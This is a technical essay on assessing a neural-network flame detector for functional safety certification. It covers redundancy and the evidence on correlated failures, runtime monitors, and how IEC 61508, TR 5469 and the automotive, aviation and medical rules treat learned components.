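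A heat-sensitive cable along the fuel line would not be affected by the position of the sun. It might miss more fires overall than the infrared sensor and still be a better second channel, because it would miss different fires from those the network misses.

Engineers can measure how much the two detectors' misses overlap by staging fires that the network misses and checking whether the other detector catches them. If it catches 59 out of 59, they can claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 percent of such fires. Multiplying that 5 percent by the network's miss rate of 0.002 gives an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ on the pair's miss rate.

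However, the 59 fires must be a fair sample of the network's misses. Finding that many misses at random would take about 30,000 flames, as many as testing the network alone to 10⁻⁴. Searches find misses faster but usually find some kinds more often than others. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude more generally that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required reliability is extremely high.

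### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1980s, many engineers assumed that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.

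All 27 programs passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson then ran them on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was correct in 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

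About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round their results. Others overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so taking the same class does not explain them.

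The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other applications, and that it does not make additional versions useless. Daniels and Tudor cite Hatton's estimate, based on the same data, that a majority vote among three programs would fail five to nine times less often than a single program. That is a worthwhile improvement, but at these failure rates it would be several hundred times if the programs failed independently.

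In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The overlap persisted across different agents and programming languages. The most common fault was in finding the smallest circle containing three points. The faulty programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

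Ron and colleagues also took a majority vote in every set of three programs. The votes averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single programs. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so voting helped far less with faults that several programs shared.

### Errors shared by trained networks

Separately trained networks can also share faults through their training data. If two suppliers use the same public collection of fire images and it has few images of flames against a low sun, both networks may perform poorly in that condition.

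Most of the recent evidence on shared errors concerns language models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research that found models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that providers train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same earlier models. It also cites Goel and colleagues' finding that errors correlate more strongly as models become more capable. The two most accurate networks may therefore not make the best pair.

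*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs written by language models also often fail on the same inputs, especially unusual ones. Using a different model reduced these shared failures most, while changing the instructions had almost no effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* summarises an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models brought less than half of the reliability gain expected if the models failed independently.

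We cannot tell from these figures how often two flame networks would fail together, since the figures come from different tasks. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, offer a way to measure this for cameras. They tested combinations of networks and camera views in a driving simulator, using two measures. Coverage is roughly the share of objects for which at least one detector is correct, and certainty is the share for which all of them are. They show that the reliability of any voting rule lies between the two.

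Leaving false alarms aside, two identical flame networks viewing the same image would have a coverage and a certainty of 0.998. If the two networks had that same miss rate but no misses in common, their coverage would be 1 and their certainty 0.996. When either network can close the valve, the joint miss rate is 1 minus the coverage. Developers should therefore report how much the networks' misses overlap, as well as each network's accuracy.

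Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, suggest using three or more learned components, which could differ in their kind of input, or in their models, training data and development teams. They believe simultaneous errors might then need no further safety measures under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, provided the components work independently. The experiments above are a reason to doubt this when only the models and teams differ. Different kinds of input are more promising, because a low sun that hides a flame from a camera need not affect a heat sensor.

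### A second channel that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby avoid estimating the covariance by asking how likely the second channel is to contain any fault. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The plant's primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. Its hard-wired backup is simple enough to make such a claim at least conceivable.

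Here, a channel is "perfect" if it will never fail critically, however long it operates. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, considers this possible for sufficiently simple software in a specific operating environment. For example, a short program that closes a valve above a fixed temperature might qualify.

Let q be the probability that the simple channel has a fault. Both channels can miss a fire only if the network misses it and the simple channel is faulty. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that a faulty simple channel fails whenever the network does. Whether the simple channel has a fault is a fixed property of its design, so it gives no information about whether the next fire will defeat the network. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

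P(both miss) ≤ p_A · q

With a 5 percent chance that the simple channel's logic has any fault, the bound is 2×10⁻³ × 0.05 = 10⁻⁴. The network then needs a demonstrated miss rate of 0.002 instead of 0.0001, which reduces the failure-free test from 29,956 flames to 1,497. The example network's miss rate is exactly at the new limit, so it would pass this test only one time in 20, and its developers would still need to improve it.

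Setting q at 5 percent is a modest claim, since Littlewood and Rushby consider 1 to 0.01 percent credible for a simple, thoroughly verified channel. However, they acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. A single failure of the simple channel in its final tests would show that it is imperfect and raise q to 1.

### What the multiplication requires

The bound assumes that a simple channel with faultless logic catches every fire that the network misses. A heat switch may miss some of these fires because wind can carry the heat away from it. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a measured quantity represents the real event better on some demands than on others, so engineers must assess this match as a reliability.

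If s is the share of the network's misses that the heat switch cannot sense, the bound becomes:

P(both miss) ≤ p_A · [q + (1 − q)s]

With s = 0.2, the result is 4.8×10⁻⁴, almost five times the original bound. The simple channel's proof covers only its logic, so the engineers must still find out which fires its sensor can detect.

The channels must also have no common cause of failure. For example, the designers might have misunderstood which section of pipe needs protection and installed both sensors in the wrong place. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such causes:

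P(both miss) ≤ C + p_A · q

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and cautious value for C, which would raise the original bound to 1.1×10⁻⁴. They also cite a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ on such claims for British civil nuclear systems. The bound for the pair cannot fall below C, however good the individual channels are.

Nobody knows p_A and q exactly, and doubts about one may affect confidence in the other. If the network fails a test, for instance, assessors may suspect that the requirements for both channels are wrong. Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule, which Littlewood and Rushby quote, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An engineer who is 95 percent confident that p_A is below 0.002 and 90 percent confident that q is below 0.05 can be at least 85 percent confident that the pair misses fewer than 1 fire in 10,000.

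Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement of perfection slightly by considering a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is practically zero. If that probability is at most ε, and q is now the chance that the channel is not quasi-perfect, it is enough to add ε to the bound.

### A network that can only add protection

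If the conventional detector meets the requirement on its own, the plant does not need to prove anything about the network's miss rate. In the example, the detector would qualify for SIL 1 even after counting both its miss rate of 10⁻² and its hardware failures. At a plant that needs only SIL 1, the network could reduce the actual miss rate to 4×10⁻⁴, but the safety case would not rely on that reduction. A plant that needs SIL 2 would have to claim some credit for the network, and so would again have to estimate the overlap.

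The network must not be able to veto the conventional detector, even to suppress false alarms from welding. If both devices had to agree before the valve closed, a miss by either would leave it open. The miss rate would then be 0.01 + 0.002 − 0.0004 = 0.0116, which is higher than that of the conventional detector alone.

A veto can also be indirect. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 on which two engines stopped in 2005 because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. One of the two computers that controlled the fuel could no longer send commands to the pumps, but the system still treated it as the healthier one. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms. A flame detection system would have the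 same weakness if it used the conventional detector only when the network reported its own fault.

### Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor can check easily defined conditions, such as whether the camera image is black or frozen. Software tools can generate a monitor that provably detects every violation of formally specified rules like these. But an image of a flame against a low sun would pass both checks. To catch such cases, the monitor must detect that an image differs from those in the training set.

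The monitor usually scores how unfamiliar each image is and acts when the score exceeds a threshold. The score may reflect how uncertain the network's answer is, or how far its internal representation of the image is from those of the training images. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar images but produces more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

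This trade-off can be poor. Nguyen and colleagues compared label-free drift checks at a target false alarm rate of 10 percent, and the checks missed between 17 and 96 percent of the harmful changes in photographs. They did so even with 50 images to work with, whereas a runtime monitor has to decide from a single scene.

Even a monitor that recognises unfamiliar images well may not catch the network's misses. The network can detect a flame in an unfamiliar image or miss one in an image that looks ordinary. If m is the share of the network's misses that the monitor does not flag, then:

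remaining miss rate = p_A · m

The miss rate would fall to 0.00034 if m were 17 percent, but only to 0.0019 if m were 96 percent. To find m, the developers must test the monitor on fires that the network misses, not just on a general collection of strange images.

### The cost of false shutdowns

The flame camera delivers about 790 million frames a year. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5 percent of them and acted on each one, it would trigger more than once a second. Even one false alarm per billion frames would cause a false shutdown about every 15 months. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row before shutting down would help less than it seems, because successive frames are so similar.

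Some alarms would be correct about the image but of little use to the plant. A monitor that recognised low sun as a dangerous condition might close the valve every clear evening, although there is almost never a fire. It could instead alert an operator or hand over to a heat sensor, which would disrupt the plant less than a shutdown. The operator or sensor would then become part of the safety function, so the engineers would need to assess that part too.

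Littlewood and Rushby compare the benefits and drawbacks by multiplying the rate of each kind of failure by its consequences. If there is one fire every ten years, the network alone misses 0.0002 fires a year. A second detector that reduces the joint miss rate to 4×10⁻⁴ lowers this to 0.00004, which prevents one missed fire in 6,250 years. If the second detector causes one false shutdown a year, a missed fire must be more than 6,250 times as harmful as a false shutdown for the detector to be worthwhile. This could well be true if people work near the fuel line. The comparison leaves out the protection that the second detector gives when the camera or processor breaks.

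False alarms can also be dangerous. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays temporarily went blank. A monitor had treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data and triggered a reset. The roll rates were real, and the monitor was following its rule correctly. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that this kind of monitor was probably unsuitable there, because a high roll rate was a poor sign of the fault it was meant to detect and a false alarm could do great harm.

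### When the monitor is also a network

Morikawa and Matsubara explain that if a monitor is sufficiently independent, engineers can treat the learned component as not safety-related and assign the component's original SIL to the monitor. This is attractive when the monitor is a short program with an exact rule. If the monitor is another network, the engineers face the same verification problem, because the monitor has its own failure region and no full specification.

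The two networks may also have learned from the same images. If some of the training images show a low sun but none shows a flame in front of it, the monitor may classify the scene as familiar while the flame network misses the fire. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that learned checkers can share vulnerabilities to deliberate deception and tampered training data, even when they come from different suppliers.

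To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor flags at least 90 percent of the network's misses, engineers would need to test the monitor on 29 representative misses, and it would have to flag every one. To find that many misses, they would have to test the network on about 14,500 randomly sampled flames. They would also need a long trial on ordinary images to measure the false shutdown rate. If the developers retrained the flame network, it might miss different fires, and the engineers would have to collect a new set of misses.

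## What functional safety standards require of learned components

Before the flame detector goes into service, an assessor (a person or company independent of the developers) has to decide whether the evidence supports a SIL 2 claim under a standard such as IEC 61508. The assessor mostly checks a calculation for hardware and the development process for software, but many of the expected software methods do not fit a neural network.

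### Techniques graded by SIL

Part 3 of IEC 61508 divides software development into phases, from requirements to later modifications, and provides tables of techniques for them. The 2010 edition rates each technique at each SIL as highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), not recommended (NR) or none of these (–). A team may leave out an HR technique or use an NR one, but it must explain why and agree this with the assessor.

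| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | Value for the flame network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding standard | HR | HR | HR | HR | Covers the program that runs the network, but not the weights |
| Semi-formal notation for requirements | R | R | HR | HR | Needs a precise description of "flame" |
| Tracing each requirement into the design | R | R | HR | HR | No group of weights corresponds to a requirement |
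| Control flow analysis | R | HR | HR | HR | Finds much the same path for every image |
| Tests that take every branch | R | R | HR | HR | A few images are enough |
| Functional (black-box) testing | HR | HR | HR | HR | Works if the test images are suitable |
| Statistical testing during validation | – | R | R | HR | Works, and puts a limit on the miss rate |

The first five techniques assume that someone has written down what the software should do, or that a reviewer can follow how it does it. The DeepXplore experiments suggest that the flame network's developers could truthfully report full branch coverage after a few images while knowing almost nothing about which flames the network misses. Black-box and statistical testing can also be used on a network. But at SIL 2 the standard recommends control flow analysis more strongly than statistical testing, and for a network those priorities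 should be reversed.

The rules on modification raise a similar problem. At every SIL, the standard highly recommends an impact analysis, in which developers identify which parts of the software a change affects and retest them. Because retraining affects the whole network, developers can conclude only that any verdict may have changed.

Developers can propose other techniques and justify them using an annex to Part 3, which lists the properties that each technique should help to achieve, such as completeness and predictable behaviour. The flame network's developers might argue that testing every pair of operating conditions serves the purpose of branch coverage better than measuring branch coverage would. This seems a good argument, but an assessor has few precedents for deciding how many conditions are enough.

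### Systematic capability

Hardware is rated by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), but systematic faults are covered by a grade called systematic capability, which runs from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade expresses how much confidence the development process gives that a component is free enough of systematic faults for a given safety integrity level (SIL). A function that needs SIL 2 normally needs components with at least SC 2. A component with a very low hardware failure rate can still fall short if its developers worked carelessly.

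Engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of systematic failures, but the introduction to the draft third edition of Part 1 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) allows them to treat the target failure measure as achieved once they have met all the requirements. A SIL 2 claim for software therefore depends on a convention that suitably careful work delivers a suitably low failure rate, not on a measured rate.

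The 2010 edition also lets engineers count two SC 1 components as SC 2 together if they are sufficiently independent and a dangerous failure requires a systematic fault in each. The rule allows a gain of one grade, and successive SIL bands differ by a factor of ten. In the example, adding an infrared sensor that also misses a fifth of what the network misses reduces the miss rate from 0.002 to 0.0004, a factor of only five. An assessor who judged independence from design documents alone could easily accept that pair for the extra grade.

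### Proven in use

Developers can also establish a component's systematic capability through a record of successful use. The component must have a restricted, clearly specified function, and its past conditions of use must match the new ones closely enough. Developers must also document that dangerous systematic faults are sufficiently unlikely. If the component has changed since the earlier use, they must show that the differences are harmless.

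A thousand plants with the flame detector would together have about 100 fires a year. At that rate, collecting the roughly 3,000 failure-free demands in Annex D's SIL 2 row would take 30 years, twice the detector's service life. Even over 15 years, the network would have a 5 percent chance of detecting every fire. The developers would have to leave the network unchanged throughout, even after the first missed fire.

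The route suits a component that faces many demands each day, provided somebody notices every failure. The third edition may change how engineers apply the route, because IEC lists a revision of Annex D with new wording, explanations and examples.

### What the 2010 edition says about artificial intelligence

The 2010 edition's software architecture table makes no recommendation on "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1 and advises against it at SIL 2, 3 and 4. People sometimes read this as a rule against any learned component above SIL 1.

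The entry is much narrower than that. It appears among methods for coping with faults while a system is running, such as retrying a failed operation or continuing with reduced functions. Part 7 describes software that forecasts and corrects faults and supports maintenance, possibly with rules derived from the specification. An example would be a program that detected a failing sensor and generated its own method of compensating. The flame network classifies images and does not correct faults, so the entry does not apply to it. A learned monitor that replaced the network's classification when it detected a likely error would be much closer to what the entry covers.

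An assessor could still reject the flame detector under the 2010 edition without mentioning artificial intelligence. The edition has no entry for a classifier trained on data, and a network cannot satisfy several of the other entries in any useful way.

### Software classes in the third edition

The draft third edition sorts software into three technology classes. Existing functional safety methods are sufficient for class I. For class II they cover only part of the problem, but engineers can identify additional methods for the rest. For class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods.

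According to the draft of Part 1, IEC 61508 applies directly to class I software, and to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on artificial intelligence and functional safety. The sentence on scope leaves out class III, although a note allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class.

The draft of Part 3 from IEC (2025) is less clear. Its scope includes class I and then lists classes II and III together, without Part 1's condition on class II. BSI's page for comments on the draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, has a note that refers readers to TS 22440 for details. Part 3 contains no techniques of its own for learned components, because the committee decided only to reference outside guidance on artificial intelligence. Part 1 seems the better guide to the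 committee's intent, since it gives the general requirements and states the condition explicitly.

The draft went to national committees in February 2025 with a warning that it could still change. The final text of IEC 61508 Part 3 reached the formal approval stage on 1 June 2026, according to the Albanian standards catalogue. A catalogue entry for Part 1 shows no result for the November vote and still lists the edition as in development, so The 61508 Association's estimate of early 2027 remains plausible.

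TS 22440 appears to be further behind. Its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which contains application examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 is published first, developers of class II software will have a standard that depends on an unfinished document.

### Classes and usage levels in TR 5469

The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report offers them as an example classification scheme and does not impose requirements.

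A single product can contain software of several classes. The libraries that multiply the flame network's weights are ordinary code, so developers can treat them as class I. TR 5469 expects deep learning models themselves to be class II or III. It also allows for learned software in class I if engineers can analyse and verify the result. For example, if a program uses past data to set the pressure trip's threshold at 12 bar, an engineer can check that number against the vessel's strength, so it doesn't matter much how the program found it.

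The boundary between classes II and III depends on whether additional methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction, so the class seems to depend on the required SIL as well as on the software. A few hundred representative flames might be enough to support a claim at SIL 1, but nobody is likely to collect the 300,000 needed at SIL 4. The same network could therefore be class II in one plant and class III in another.

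The second part of the scheme is the usage level, which describes how the component can affect safety.

| Usage level | Role of the learned component | Example at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | The network decides whether to close the valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network that reports a dirty lens to technicians |
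| B1 | Used only in development, where it can make decisions automatically | A program that chooses the alarm threshold |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A program that suggests test images to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network that helps prevent leaks, so fires become rarer |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer that forecasts fuel use |

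Level C also covers a component that clearly adds protection and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. A flame-detection network would therefore be level C if it ran alongside a conventional detector that meets the required SIL by itself.

For class II software at levels A1 to C, the scheme requires "an appropriate set of requirements", which depends on the level. For class III at the same levels, according to the report, no suitable set is known. This is strange for a network that only supplements a conventional detector that is sufficient on its own, because the safety case does not rely on the network. The plant could reasonably install a class III network in that role, but its engineers would have to justify this without guidance from the scheme.

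Levels A1 to C also exclude components that continue to learn during operation, such as a detector that adjusts its weights after every false alarm. The flame network is frozen, so this rule does not exclude it.

A human supervisor does not remove the need for this evidence. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because its caution seems pointless, not knowing that the car is responding to black ice. Similarly, an operator at the plant could cancel a correct hydrogen flame alarm because they could not see the flame in daylight.

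### How developers would set acceptance criteria

TR 5469 divides the making and use of a learned component into acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data, and processing new inputs. Developers choose desirable properties for each stage, select methods to check them, and then decide what result is good enough.

One desirable property of the flame network's data would be that the images represent fires at the plant. To check this, the developers could compare the share of low-sun images with weather records and require at least 300 low-sun flames. They could require the trained network to miss no more than five of 1,900 test flames and, in operation, the stored-image check to detect a stuck answer within a minute. They would have to justify their choice of each threshold.

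According to the report, developers should connect such thresholds to a general principle for accepting risk, and the principle they choose can change whether a system passes. GAMAB, a French principle, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. The flame network, which misses 2 fires in 1,000, would easily pass if it replaced the conventional detector, which misses 1 in 100. ALARP requires developers to reduce risk as low as is reasonably practicable. Developers would fail this test if they knew that almost all the misses occurred against a low sun and could cheaply train the network on more such images, but did nothing.

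### Road vehicles

Car makers have a separate standard for harm that occurs even though nothing has broken and the software does what its developers intended. ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality, covers the limits of sensors and algorithms as well as foreseeable misuse. TR 5469 notes that one annex of ISO 21448 deals with machine learning.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios directly and search for unknown ones through road driving, simulation and analysis. They aim to make the remaining risk from both groups acceptable. Waymo's cars failed at stopped school buses, probably in a hazardous scenario that its developers did not know about at first.

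Under the standard, each manufacturer chooses its own acceptance criterion, for instance from accident statistics for human drivers, rather than meeting one permitted accident rate for every car. It then derives a validation target from the criterion, such as a number of kilometres without a certain kind of event. The manufacturer can choose lenient values, but an assessor can see and challenge them. After release, the manufacturer must watch for new hazards in the field and evaluate them, which may lead to a change and further tests.

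ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on artificial intelligence in vehicles. It treats a dataset as having its own requirements, faults and life cycle. If a vehicle has to recognise pedestrians in rain, the developers should be able to trace that need to suitable images and check the labels. They then combine their evidence in an assurance argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers monitoring after release and reassessing changed components, but it sets no universal limit on a network's error rate.

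### Aviation

Aviation rules set probability targets for failures of whole aircraft systems. For large aeroplanes, a failure condition that could destroy the aircraft should have a probability below about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Software has no separate failure-rate target, and its assurance level under DO-178C does not imply one. A learned component fits neither approach well, because its errors come from software but can be frequent enough to measure.

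*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA asks applicants to describe the conditions in which the component will operate, show that their data represent those conditions adequately, and keep the test data separate from the training data. It also asks for quantified bounds on how much performance may differ between the available data and new data. Applicants must account for the component's errors in the safety assessment of the whole system.

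This comes closer to a measured failure probability than the draft of IEC 61508 does. But a few thousand images cannot support a figure of 10⁻⁹, so an aircraft designer would still need other systems to limit the effect of an error.

EASA's paper does not cover components that learn in flight. Operators have to record data and monitor safety in service. Retraining a network is a design change that needs new evidence before the network is used.

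The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its drafts focus on components that finish training before they enter service, and add requirements for data and model development to the existing processes for aircraft software and electronics. Test data must suit the defined operating conditions, the system safety assessment deals with residual risk, and changes go through controlled verification again. The drafts rely on existing in-service monitoring of aircraft. They grade the rigour of the work but set no general permitted error rate for networks.

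### Planned changes to medical devices

Medical software has the most developed arrangement for updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan together with a device. FDA's guidance on these plans for devices with artificial intelligence (2024) recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them
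- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. The protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software and evaluate it, and what acceptance criteria it will use. The test data should represent the intended patients and remain separate from the training data. If a new version fails the criteria, the manufacturer does not release it. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

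The manufacturer proposes limits on sensitivity or error rate for its particular device, since FDA gives no universal figure. FDA weighs the remaining risk against the medical benefit. The plan should also explain how the manufacturer will monitor the updated device and respond if it performs worse than expected.

The flame detector's developers could adopt the same idea. Before the first sale, they could agree with the assessor that any version retrained on low-sun images must pass a new test of 1,900 flames with at most five misses, and must detect every flame that the old version detected in a separate recorded set. They would also have to limit the number of attempts. If a network just at the permitted miss rate has a 5 percent chance of passing one test, it has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests.

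| Document | Test data | Monitoring in use | After an update | Number set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Known scenarios and a search for unknown ones | Field monitoring for new hazards | Reassess the change and test again | Manufacturer derives a target |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Datasets traced to safety requirements | Measures during operation | Reassess the component and the argument | None for all networks |
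| EASA guidance | Representative data, with a separate test set | Data recording and safety monitoring | Fresh evidence before use | System targets, but none for all networks |
| SAE/EUROCAE drafts | Data suited to defined conditions | Existing in-service processes | Controlled change and verification | Graded rigour, no error rate |
| FDA guidance | Representative patients, with separate test data | Monitoring set out in the plan | Tests agreed in advance | Limits for each device |

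### The flame detector under the draft rules

If the final text keeps the conditions in the 2025 draft of Part 1, the flame network would be at usage level A1, because its output determines whether the valve closes, and its developers would want the assessor to accept it as class II.

The assessor could not certify the network itself as "SIL 2". A note in the draft allows the standard to apply to part of a safety function but rules out a final SIL statement for that part. A SIL applies to the complete function, from camera to valve, so the same network might be part of a SIL 2 function in one plant and only a SIL 1 function in another.

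| Claim | Evidence | What an assessor could do |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware has a PFD of 0.0044 | Failure rates and yearly proof tests | Accept it by existing methods |
| The valve logic acts on the verdicts correctly | Code review, tests or a proof | Accept it as class I software |
| The processor runs the network as designed | Tests of the libraries and comparison with known outputs | Accept it, largely by existing methods |
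| The training images cover the plant's conditions | Weather records and a list of conditions | Check the records, but without an agreed measure of completeness |
| The miss rate is below 0.0056 | At most five misses in 1,900 flames | Check the statistics, but without an agreed way to turn them into systematic capability |
| A retrained version is as good as the old one | Recorded images and new test flames | Check the results, but without an agreed limit on new misses |
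| A monitor catches the remaining misses | Tests on flames that the network missed | Check the results, but without an agreed detection rate |

The assessor could accept the first three claims today. The other four determine whether the detector recognises fires, and IEC 61508 leaves any additional requirements for them to TS 22440. Until that specification is finished, the developers and the assessor must negotiate the methods and thresholds for each product.

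The claim about the miss rate shows the difficulty best. The test supports the limit of 0.0056 that follows from Braband and Schäbe's proposal, but IEC 61508 requires systematic capability, and there is no table for converting a result on 1,900 test flames into SC 2. TR 5469 describes extending the statistical assumptions used for hardware and proven-in-use software to the operating environment of a learned component, which it calls a relatively novel approach. Assessors might disagree about whether to accept such an argument.

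At a plant that needs only SIL 1, where the conventional detector is enough on its own, the assessor would mainly check that the network could not delay, block or disable the detector.

### The dispute over certification

Supporters of process evidence argue that an assessor can certify a learned component without measuring its failure probability. IEC 61508 already works this way for ordinary software, and few developers could measure the failure rate of a program good enough for SIL 3 or 4. Instead, the assessor examines a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument can cover wrong labels, missing weather conditions, weak access controls and poor plans for updates. A miss rate would not reveal most of these problems, and it may have been measured on badly chosen test flames.

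UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, relies heavily on a safety case. It requires a thorough argument without prescribing exactly how to make it, and the preface to its 2019 draft warned that conformance would not guarantee a safe vehicle. Its supporters can reasonably answer that no standard can guarantee this, and that a visible argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge.

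The opposing view is that a SIL 2 certificate gives a plant an unsupported PFD range if nobody has evidence that the network misses fewer than 1 flame in 100. The plant uses that range to calculate how much protection it has. Defending a process by its past success is also a statistical argument, as Littlewood and Strigini observed of aviation's record.

Certifying the detector seems to need both process evidence and measurement. A version with perfect records of its data, training and reviews may still miss every flame against a low sun if nobody has tested it on a representative set of flames. Suppose another version detected 2,995 representative flames without a miss, but its developers kept poor records. The test is strong evidence for the version tested, but without records nobody can be sure that the factory is still installing that version or that the flames were absent from its training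 data.

The dispute is over whether following the process makes a low failure rate likely enough. IEC bases its requirements for systematic faults on industry experience and judgement, which is reasonable for ordinary control software, where engineers have decades of practice. TR 5469 refers to a robust body of knowledge on avoiding systematic failures in software without artificial intelligence, but warns that learned components follow a different development paradigm. An assessor therefore cannot assume that careful work makes a low failure rate as likely for a network as for ordinary software.

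For the flame detector at SIL 2, the stronger case is for requiring a measurement. Its miss rate is high enough to measure with a few thousand flames, and the process has no record that could replace the test. Process evidence is still necessary because it links the measured result to the delivered version and the plant's conditions. At SIL 4, the developers could not realistically measure the miss rate, and a well-documented process would not supply the missing evidence. An assessor should refuse a SIL 4 claim that depends on the network alone.
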